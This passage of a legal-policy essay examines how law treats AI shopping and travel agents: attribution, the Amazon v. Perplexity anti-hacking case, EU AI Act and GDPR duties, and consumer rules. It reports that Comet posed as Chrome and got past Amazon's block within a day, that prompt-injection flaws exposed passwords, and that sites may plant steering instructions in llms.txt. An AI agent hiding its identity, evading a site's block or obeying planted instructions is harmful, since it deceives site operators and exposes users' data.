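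Attributing an action to someone has never required that anyone predict it. The airline cannot inspect the agent, whereas the user chose to employ it and wanted the ticket. Businesses have long been bound by poor purchases that employees made within their apparent authority, and employees, like AI agents, are not deterministic. UETA's drafters also foresaw the problem. In their official comments, they describe an electronic agent as its user's tool, acknowledge that they had preset programs in mind, and invite courts to read the definition more broadly if software learns to act autonomously.

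This reply is convincing in the airline's case. Without attribution, a customer could keep a good ticket and blame the agent for a bad one, and airlines would stop selling to agents. The difficulty raised by *Quoine* remains in the rarer disputes that depend on what a party knew. The Model Law avoids part of it by applying a test of what a party could reasonably have expected.

Whether the operator should compensate the user is a separate question from attribution. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that a human travel agent who booked the wrong date might have to pay for it, but under US law an AI agent cannot be held responsible. The user would have to bring a claim against the company behind the agent, whose terms may limit what it owes. At the November conference that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued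 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

Wagman would ask which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Sometimes that is the user, who gave a vague instruction, and sometimes the operator, whose model misread a clear one. When card companies introduced chip cards, they similarly made whichever side had not adopted the chip pay for certain counterfeit fraud, which gave merchants and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A comparable rule for agents might make an operator that had not built in a mandate check pay for mistakes the check would have caught. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the payment protocols will agree on such a rule, since each would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

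## Whether anti-hacking law lets a site exclude an agent

A mandate can show that the user wanted a purchase, but the airline may not want to deal with agents at all. If it cannot reliably recognise them, it may ask a court to keep their operator out. In the United States, companies have tried to do this with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. Amazon used it against Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that Amazon would probably lose on this claim because the user, rather than Perplexity, enters Amazon's store with Comet. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no other federal appeals court had considered how the CFAA applies to such agents.

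### From the complaint to the appeal

Comet has an optional assistant that can search Amazon's store and buy things in the user's own account. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that an earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro", began placing orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed.

Amazon says it first detected Comet's assistant in its store in August 2025. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier that month, and Perplexity released an update that got past it within a day. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents openly. Perplexity would not adopt a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, and publicly called Amazon's legal threat bullying.

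Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It argued that Perplexity was trespassing, and that using "code rather than a lockpick" made the trespass no more lawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the court decides the case. Amazon had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she barred Perplexity from using agents in those accounts or creating accounts for them, and ordered it to destroy the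 data it had obtained there. She rejected Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover losses the order might cause.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it until the appeal was decided, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. The appeals court set the injunction aside in August.

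Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, and eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the original case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. It also reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. That statement may concern which computers contact Amazon, the fact on which the August ruling rests.

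### What Amazon had to show

To win damages under the part of the CFAA that Amazon relied on, a company has to show that the defendant:

- intentionally accessed a computer;
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had;
- obtained information by doing so;
- obtained it from a "protected computer", which covers practically any computer connected to the Internet; and
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

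Earlier disputes were mostly about authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them, not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public pages is not access "without authorization". An airline could therefore hardly accuse the trip agent of hacking for reading its public fares.

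The precedent that helped Amazon most was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that brought together a person's accounts on several social networks, and its members gave it their Facebook passwords. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power carried on. As Jones Day (2026) summarises the decision, a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and access after such a letter is unauthorised. The judges compared Facebook to a bank, which can ban someone from the building even if a customer has lent that person the key to a safe-deposit box.

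If that reasoning applied to Comet, Amazon's letter of 31 October would have largely established its case. Any site could then shut an agent out of its customers' accounts by sending the agent's operator a similar letter.

### Whose access it was

The appeal turned on an earlier step that *Power Ventures* had barely examined, namely who does the accessing. The court relied on this account of how Comet works:

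1. The user asks the assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instructions and sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls this the decisive fact.

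The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, which can mean an individual or a company. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had used that tool to access Amazon's computers. It concluded that the user had, because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers did not.

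At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung had tried another description, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy", he said, according to the news report carried by Stockopedia. Judge Milan Smith's August decision, which Tung joined, did not adopt that description.

The court left *Power Ventures* in place but distinguished it. Power had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site, and the 2016 judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it had permission. The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. The court in that case declined to treat this as access. Comet's assistant does much more than the extension did, but neither company's own servers contacted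 the platform.

The judges also drew on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA uses the same words for the crime and for the private claim, so a broad reading in Amazon's lawsuit would also widen the crime. The judges feared that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI browser.

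Their own reading, which treats the user as the one who accesses the site, does not necessarily increase that risk. Customers have permission to use their own accounts, and *Power Ventures* itself held that breaking a website's terms is not enough to violate the CFAA. This might differ for someone whose account Amazon had closed.

The California claim also failed because the court again attributed the access to the user. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the California law is broader because it also covers causing access. This makes the result less obvious, since Perplexity's instructions arguably did cause the browser to open particular pages, although only after the user had asked for something.

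The judges kept the decision narrow, writing that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The ruling concerns a temporary order and is based on the evidence available at that stage, so the lawsuit continues.

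### Agents outside the user's browser

The holding fits an agent that works in the user's own browser. The trip agent's operator is in California, so if the airline sued there over an agent built like Comet, the court would have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Federal courts elsewhere in the United States can disagree, and courts in Germany or Singapore would apply their own laws.

Courts have not settled whether the holding covers a browser that runs on the operator's servers. Meta's Muse uses such a browser, so a computer that Meta controls sends the requests to Amazon.

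Meta could argue that this makes no difference, because the user still sets the task and the agent is still not a person. On this view, the cloud browser is a computer the user borrows. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a similar copyright case. Cablevision offered its customers a video recorder that ran on the company's equipment, and the court decided that the customers, who pressed the button, made the recordings.

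Amazon would reply that Meta is a company, which the statute covers, and that Meta's machines contact Amazon's after Amazon has asked Meta to stay away. These facts are much closer to those in *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray similarly warns that the result may change if the agent communicates directly with another company's servers. Amazon seems to have the better argument, since the fact that protected Perplexity is missing, but a court would still have to decide how much weight to give the user's instructions. The answer matters because most agent traffic now probably comes from operators' servers.

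If an agent calls an airline's service directly with a token the airline issued, the airline has given permission, and the CFAA hardly matters. It could matter if the airline cancelled the token and the operator found another way to access the service. The legal position would then depend largely on whether the new requests came from the operator's computers or the user's.

Running an agent in the customer's browser now carries the least legal risk, and it is also the hardest design for a site to detect. An operator that wants to avoid a CFAA claim therefore has a reason to move its agent there, but this does little for the customer's privacy. Comet runs on the customer's computer but sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, so pictures of an account page can reach the operator under either design.

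Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what else an operator does for its users. He compares Perplexity with RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, RMG also routed the brokers' requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG in 2007 on several legal theories. An operator whose agents run in users' browsers might lose its protection if it helped them evade blocks, but no court has said when that would happen.

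### Security and consumer choice

Amazon's strongest argument is that an agent in a customer's account can put more than the customer's own interests at risk. The agent can see past orders and spend money, and if it poses as Chrome, Amazon cannot tell whether a strange order came from the customer, a faulty agent or a thief. PPC Land reports that researchers at Brave Software and LayerX found serious flaws in Comet between August and October 2025, including some that let attackers steal passwords and private data through prompt injection. A customer may choose to take that risk, but Amazon would have to deal with many of the resulting complaints.

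Amazon also claims a right to choose its business partners. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. She said online travel agencies work with airlines in the same way. But using Comet is closer to sending an assistant to a shop with a list than to using a delivery app, because the customer already has an account with Amazon and buys from it directly.

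EFF supported Perplexity in the appeal. Firefox maker Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI, and others backed its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF later called the decision legally and technically right because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes another brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, which warned that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information with automated tools. For example, a reporter might need such a tool to check whether a shop charges people different prices, and the shop would have reason to forbid it.

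The dispute is also about competition. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its total revenue. An agent that picks the cheapest suitable product may ignore sponsored results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity has accused Amazon of trying to stop customers from avoiding its advertising. Judge Smith was sympathetic to the wider point, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

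Comet's security flaws are real, whatever Amazon's advertising interests. But they are a better reason to require agents to identify themselves, or to add checks before a payment, than to exclude all agents, even secure ones. Consumer choice also doesn't explain why Comet should present itself as Chrome. Perplexity's best answer is that Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself so that Amazon could block it, and Chen and colleagues' measurements show that agents do lose access on many sites when they identify themselves honestly.

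The court's reading of the CFAA seems right mainly because the statute is a criminal law against breaking into computers, and Amazon's interpretation would have let each site's owner decide which software a customer could use without risking prosecution. Amazon can pursue its security and business interests in other ways that do not carry this risk.

### Contract, trespass and blocking

Breach of contract is the most promising legal claim left to a site. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, after hiQ's success under the CFAA, the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The two sides then agreed to a judgment against hiQ that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

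A breach-of-contract claim is harder to bring against an agent operator that has never accepted the site's terms. If Perplexity really managed its own Amazon accounts for "Buy with Pro", its position would be weak, because account holders normally have to accept the terms. With Comet, the customer holds the account and has accepted the terms. A site might argue that the operator knowingly led customers to break their contracts, but it would have to prove more than for a simple breach.

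Its claim against the customer is more straightforward but less attractive. An airline that sued a passenger for using an agent would have trouble proving much loss, since it sold the ticket at its normal price. It would be more likely to close the account or cancel the passenger's frequent-flyer membership. Goldman worries that if sites rely heavily on such terms, people would have to check whether they had permission before visiting each site with an agent. The traveller to Singapore asked for a flight and a hotel and may never see the terms of the sites the agent visits.

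Ropes & Gray also lists trespass to chattels, interference with someone else's movable property, in this case a server. In California, the owner has to show that the intrusion damaged the computer or impaired its operation. Thousands of agents searching for fares at once might impair a server, but one agent booking one flight would not. Amazon alleges that tracking and blocking Comet imposed significant costs, but spending money to keep an agent out is different from having the agent slow down a server.

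A site can also block an agent without going to court. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to the store then saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. When Meta launched Muse, it said that passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them but not see them. The two statements may both be accurate, since Meta still stores the passwords on its systems even if the agent cannot see them.

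Blocking works only while the site can recognise the agent, and Perplexity's August 2025 update suggests that this period can be short. But evading a block is legally riskier for an operator whose agents run in its own cloud. If Meta changed Muse to evade Amazon's block, Amazon would have a stronger hacking claim than the one it brought against Perplexity, because it could point to an explicit refusal, a technical barrier that Meta had circumvented and requests from Meta's own computers.

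## What regulation requires, and of whom

Anti-hacking law matters when a site wants to keep an agent out, while regulation imposes duties in advance that public authorities can enforce even if nobody sues. Legislators wrote few of these rules with Web agents in mind. The law firm Steptoe describes EU law on agents as a set of overlapping older instruments, with no framework specific to agents. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore have also relied mainly on general law and voluntary guidance.

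The most detailed regulation is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official advice, explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

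### Roles under the AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes.

The Californian company that runs the trip agent is a provider and must comply because it offers the agent in the EU. The traveller is neither a provider nor a deployer, since the Act does not cover private use. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, confirms this. If the traveller's employer used the same agent to book a business trip, the employer would be a deployer.

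| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties in December 2026 | Possible later duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; manage systemic risks if the model is among the most capable | None scheduled |
| Agent operator | Provider of an AI system | Avoid harmful manipulation, disclose that the agent is AI, mark generated content | Full high-risk requirements, if the agent's purpose includes a high-risk use |
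| Business using an agent | Deployer | Avoid prohibited uses, label deepfakes and some published text | Human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk uses |
| Private user | None | None | None |
| Site | None, unless it offers or uses AI itself | None | None |
| Intermediary | None for passing on traffic | None | None |

Providers and deployers must also support the AI literacy of their staff, a duty that legislators softened in 2026.

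The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can help determine whether it poses systemic risk. Developers of models that pose such risk must consider how people will use them in agents. This obligation can lead to better resistance to prompt injection, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether a particular agent should buy a particular ticket.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

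Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts.

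The second part goes further than Article 50(1), which mentions only that people are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An operator could therefore dispute the duty to name the user, but would have a weaker case for hiding that its agent is AI.

The duty protects people, so it does not cover background exchanges between programs whose output nobody is meant to see. The trip agent does not have to disclose itself under Article 50 when it calls the airline's booking service. If it emails the hotel's reception desk, it should identify itself, because a clerk may read the message. Operators often cannot predict whether an agent will contact a person or a program. The European Commission advises them to build agents that disclose themselves wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

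Signed requests alone would not satisfy this duty. The guidelines treat machine-readable marks as insufficient if the person cannot perceive them, and the hotel's clerk will not see a signature in a request header. A sentence at the top of an email also does not help the airline's server recognise the agent.

An agent should also remind its own user that it is AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. One notice is usually enough in other cases, but the Commission expects more where people need to keep control of an agent's actions. The reminder need not include the running total.

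Article 50 separately requires synthetic text, images, audio and video to be marked in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply (European Commission, 2026). The marks make the origin of generated content easier to detect, but they do not show who authorised a purchase.

### When a general-purpose agent becomes high-risk

The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems cover high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Booking travel is not one of them. But users decide what to do with a general-purpose agent after buying it, and an agent that books flights could also rank job applicants.

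Classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, according to the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. An argument set out by DLA Piper (2026), that the user defines this purpose because the user determines the specific use, does not fit that definition.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use.

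Suppose a small hotel asks the trip agent to rank job applicants. There are two main possibilities:

- The operator advertises the agent as suitable for any office task. Its intended purpose then includes recruitment, and the operator has to meet the requirements for a high-risk system.
- The operator consistently excludes recruitment in its advertising, instructions and terms. The hotel changes the intended purpose by using the agent this way, and may take on the provider's duties itself.

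In the second case, a hotel that cannot inspect the model would have to meet requirements meant for the company that built the system. This gives operators a reason to describe their agents narrowly, even if the agents can still do the work the description excludes. Blocking that work in software would be a better safeguard and would make the written limit more credible.

Even so, the Commission's approach is better than letting each user define the purpose. A private user has no duties under the Act, so if users defined the purpose, an operator could sell an agent for every use and leave nobody responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements.

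Operators also couldn't avoid classification by dividing the work among several agents. Freshfields reports that, under the draft guidelines, authorities would assess linked systems with a combined purpose as a whole. AAIF, an industry foundation, advises businesses to recheck the classification whenever an agent's purpose, data access or tools change. This is practical for a company's recruitment tool, but less so for an agent that a user can redirect in one sentence.

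The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for agents, because operators update them often.

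The Commission has also promised to adopt its final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. The technical standards are further behind. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance, and it covers quality management. Operators therefore know when the requirements will apply, but not yet exactly how to show that they meet them.

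### Who supervises the operator

The July amendment also changed who enforces the Act. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for most systems whose model and software come from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems.

If Muse runs on Meta's own model, the AI Office supervises it. A German authority would normally supervise a German start-up that built an agent on another company's model. Since Meta's and OpenAI's products sent most of the agent traffic in HUMAN's October data, the AI Office in Brussels may supervise most of the agents that visit European sites.

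Under the European Union's amendment, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, and require an operator to preserve data. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to investigate, and the office must reply within four months. Providers that break the disclosure rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The office may have trouble using these powers widely. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. The count excludes national authorities and other parts of the Commission, but the team is small for one that must test fast-changing models from the largest technology companies.

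### Who controls the personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data for a controller and follows its instructions. With an agent, the user sets the goal, the model chooses which details to send where, and the operator designs and runs the software.

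The traveller is exempt when organising a private holiday, but the exemption does not extend to companies that provide the means. The operator is a controller at least when it processes data for its own purposes, such as improving its model or detecting abuse. Its role in making the booking is less certain, because it could argue that it is only a processor carrying out the traveller's instructions. But the operator, not the traveller, decides which screenshots to collect, where to store them and when to delete them, so treating it as a controller seems more realistic.

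The answer is clearer for a business trip, where the employer decides why the agent needs the employee's data and is normally the controller. The operator can be the employer's processor if their contract limits the operator to the employer's purposes. If the operator also uses the data to train its own model, it becomes a controller for that use.

The airline and hotel are responsible for their own booking records if the GDPR applies to them. The Court of Justice divided responsibility in a similar way in *Fashion ID* (2019), a case about a shop that embedded Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The shop shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By analogy, an operator could be responsible for its agent sending a passport number to a hotel, but not for the hotel later selling the number.

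Controllers must limit the personal data they process to what the purpose requires. Screenshots make this difficult because an image of an airline account may include past trips and contact details that the agent doesn't need. Information about a disability or illness has stronger protection, and processing it often requires explicit consent.

Sending the data to Singapore raises a further problem, because the GDPR's rules on international transfers may apply. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, finalised guidelines on this in 2023. Under these, the rules do not apply when a customer enters their own details on a foreign shop's site, but they do apply when an online travel agency in the EU collects a customer's details and sends them to a hotel in New York.

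An agent can resemble either case. When it fills in a form in the traveller's browser, the traveller's computer sends the details directly to the hotel, but when the operator's cloud sends them, the operator looks more like the travel agency. An exception for transfers needed to perform a contract could cover an occasional hotel booking, but would not cover sending the traveller's details to every hotel under consideration.

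The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Lawmakers were mainly thinking of institutions that decide about people, for example by refusing them credit. An agent that buys a non-refundable ticket changes its user's legal position, but the user asked it to. The restriction fits better when a hotel's agent automatically rejects a guest because of a profile.

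Regulators have begun to publish advice on these problems. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office stressed that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. It identified unclear controller roles, overly broad purposes and excessive access to data as risks. Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents the following month. Neither document creates new law. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process, so companies could not yet rely on it.

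### When an agent steers the choice

An agent may choose a hotel because it suits the traveller or because the hotel paid the agent's operator. EU consumer law requires traders to disclose paid placement in search results. A service that lets consumers search offers from different traders must also explain the main factors behind its ranking.

These rules are written for a consumer who sees a list. An agent may compare 40 hotels and return one, and whether a single recommendation counts as a search result is untested. The general ban on misleading omissions probably fills most of this gap, because a traveller would want to know, before approving the choice, that a commission influenced it. The European Commission also notes that consumer-law duties still apply even when the use of AI is obvious.

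The law is less clear when a site tries to influence the agent, for instance through instructions in its llms.txt file. The test under consumer law is whether a practice misleads an average consumer or distorts that person's decisions. If a hotel hides a false claim where only agents read it, the traveller never sees it. A court could still consider the claim's effect on the traveller's purchase, and it should, because otherwise a hotel could avoid the rules by misleading the buyer's software. But an instruction to "prefer our own rooms" that contains no false claim would be harder to challenge.

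The AI Act's ban on manipulation won't close this gap. It applies only to AI systems that distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A plain text file is not an AI system, and being overcharged for a hotel room is also unlikely to count as significant harm.

EU law also requires an online trader to make sure that the consumer expressly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If the consumer places the order by pressing a button, its label must make that obligation clear. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a dispute about a hotel booked on Booking.com, the Court of Justice held that the label must be judged only by the words on the button. An agent can press a correctly labelled button without its user seeing it. When an agent sends an order directly to a booking service, there is no button, so the seller needs some other acknowledgement, perhaps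 a signed mandate.

Selling a flight and a hotel together can create further duties. Under the EU's package travel rules, two services may form a package even if the traveller has separate contracts with their suppliers, for instance if the traveller selects both at one point of sale before agreeing to pay. The organiser must then take responsibility for the whole package and arrange protection for the traveller's payments in case it becomes insolvent. An agent that fills in forms on two independent sites does not obviously sell a package, but an operator with its own checkout for both services comes closer to selling one.

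### Rules outside the European Union

The most specific documents on agents outside the EU are mostly voluntary, while the binding laws are more general.

| Place | Instrument | Whom it mainly concerns | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, January 2026 | Organisations deploying agents | No |
| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act | Organisations handling personal data | Yes |
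| China | Algorithm recommendation rules, 2022 | Online services that rank or recommend | Yes |
| China | Generative AI measures, 2023, and labelling rules, 2025 | Providers of AI services and content platforms | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Competition and Markets Authority guidance on AI agents, March 2026 | Businesses using agents with consumers | No, but it explains binding consumer law |
| United Kingdom | Information Commissioner's report on agentic AI, January 2026 | Developers and users of agents | No, but data protection law is |
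| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Agent Standards Initiative, February 2026 | Developers and standards bodies | No |
| United States | Federal Trade Commission Act | Businesses that treat consumers unfairly or deceptively | Yes |
| California | Bot disclosure law, 2019 | People and companies that use bots to influence sales or votes | Yes |
| California | Frontier AI law SB 53, 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Yes |

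Singapore's framework comes closest to describing how an organisation should govern an agent. It recommends assessing risks before deployment, limiting the agent's tools and data, making named people responsible, and requiring human approval at important points. It also covers technical controls and what users need to know. A hotel that followed it would probably limit what its booking agent could offer without a manager's approval. The framework is voluntary, but the hotel must still comply with Singapore's privacy law when it stores the guest's details.

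China's rules are less specific to agents but legally stronger. The 2022 rules forbid services from using algorithms to give consumers unreasonably different prices or terms based on their preferences or buying habits. They could apply to a Chinese shopping service that charged a customer more because the customer's agent rarely compared prices.

Under the British consumer guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does towards consumers, just as it is for an employee's conduct, even if another company supplied the agent. The regulator can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance covers a hotel's agent that invents a discount, but contains much less about a customer's own agent that buys the wrong room.

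In the United States, federal standards work covers agent security, identity and communication between agents. It could influence how sites recognise agents, but companies don't have to adopt the results. California's bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to influence a sale. The state's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which has little bearing on an ordinary booking.

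### Three jurisdictions on one trip

The traveller is in Germany, the agent operator in California and the hotel in Singapore. EU law can apply to the operator because it offers its agent to people in Germany, but it is less certain to apply to the hotel. The GDPR applies to the hotel if it targets people in the EU, for example by advertising to Germans, but not merely because they can open its website. The special consumer protection in EU choice-of-law rules also excludes services supplied entirely abroad, so Singapore law will usually govern the hotel contract.

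| Step | Main duties | What the rules discussed here leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent takes the instruction | The operator must supply the service it promised, explain its use of personal data and disclose the AI unless this is obvious | No specific duty to enforce the $900 limit in code |
| 2. It reads public pages | The airline must show the full fare, and the operator must not hide paid recommendations | No general duty for the agent to identify itself to a site |
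| 3. It logs in | The operator and the airline must protect personal data | No duty for the airline to offer a separate login for agents |
| 4. It books the flight | The airline must provide information about the price and the obligation to pay | No duty to prove that the user wanted this particular flight |
| 5. It deals with the hotel's agent | Privacy law covers the traveller's details; an agent in contact with a clerk should disclose itself | No AI Act disclosure between two programs, and no common record of their negotiation |
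| 6. It pays | The payment provider must follow authentication rules | No duty for the hotel or the bank to know about the $900 limit |

Some of these duties are in tension. The Commission wants an agent to disclose whom it acts for, while the GDPR requires it to reveal no more personal data than necessary. An agent that gives the user's name only when it makes a booking would usually satisfy both. If it is only asking a clerk about late arrival, it is less clear whether saying it acts for "a customer" would satisfy the Commission's guidelines.

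Keeping records can cause a sharper conflict. A full log helps an authority reconstruct what the agent did, but the GDPR limits how long a company may keep personal data, and a foreign court may order the company to keep it longer. In May 2025, a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order is not automatically a valid reason to keep or transfer data. An operator in California could therefore receive a German traveller's request to delete a log and a US court order to preserve it.

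The traveller may also have to deal with several authorities, each of which would investigate only part of the errand. The AI Office or a national AI regulator could examine the agent's disclosures, a data protection authority could examine its use of screenshots, and a consumer authority could examine a hidden commission.

### Rules for models and rules for sequences

Kolt (2025) argues in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* that agents pose different risks from systems that only produce content, because agents take actions in pursuit of goals. This is a problem for rules based on examining a model before release or classifying a system by its intended use. The trip agent could pass a safety test and have a harmless purpose, yet still cause trouble through the order of its actions.

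An agent might reserve three refundable rooms, compare them and cancel two just before the deadline. This causes little difficulty if one traveller does it, but if 100,000 agents do, hotels will turn away guests because of rooms that nobody intends to use. Every booking could be lawful, and testing one agent might not reveal the problem. Chaffer and colleagues similarly warn that harm can build up through interactions between agents, even when each agent is limited and well specified. They add that companies might move their activity to countries with more favourable liability rules.

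The reply is that general law already applies to the people and companies behind the agents. Kolt accepts much of this, writing that because of existing law "we are by no means starting with a blank slate". Consumer law can apply to the operator's hidden commission, privacy law to its unnecessary screenshots, and contract law to the traveller's bookings. EU law on digital services also requires a paid agent to work as promised. If the operator advertised a reliable spending limit and the agent exceeded it, the traveller could demand a remedy from the operator without any special law on agents. Courts decide separately who must compensate the traveller for a loss.

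This reply works best when one identifiable company has broken an existing duty. It works less well for the 100,000 reservations, where each user may have followed the hotel's cancellation terms. It also depends on someone being able to find out what happened. The operator has the agent's log, the airline and hotel have their own, and an intermediary may have seen only the requests. The AI Office can order an operator under its supervision to preserve its data, but that order does not by itself provide the hotel's records in Singapore.

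The Commission's draft rule on assessing linked systems as a whole would help where one company splits a high-risk task among its own agents. But the traveller's and hotel's agents have different owners and opposing aims, so they would be hard to treat as one system with a combined purpose.

Better public information would help regulators find such problems earlier. Kolt and colleagues built an index of 67 agents from public documents and correspondence with developers. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. These figures date from early 2025 and measure only disclosure, so some companies may have run tests without publishing them. The AI Act's disclosure rule does not require an ordinary agent operator to publish such tests. A hotel can therefore learn that it is dealing with AI but not whether anyone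 has tested how thousands of copies behave when they all look for a room.

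## Harm that spans several sites, and who answers for it

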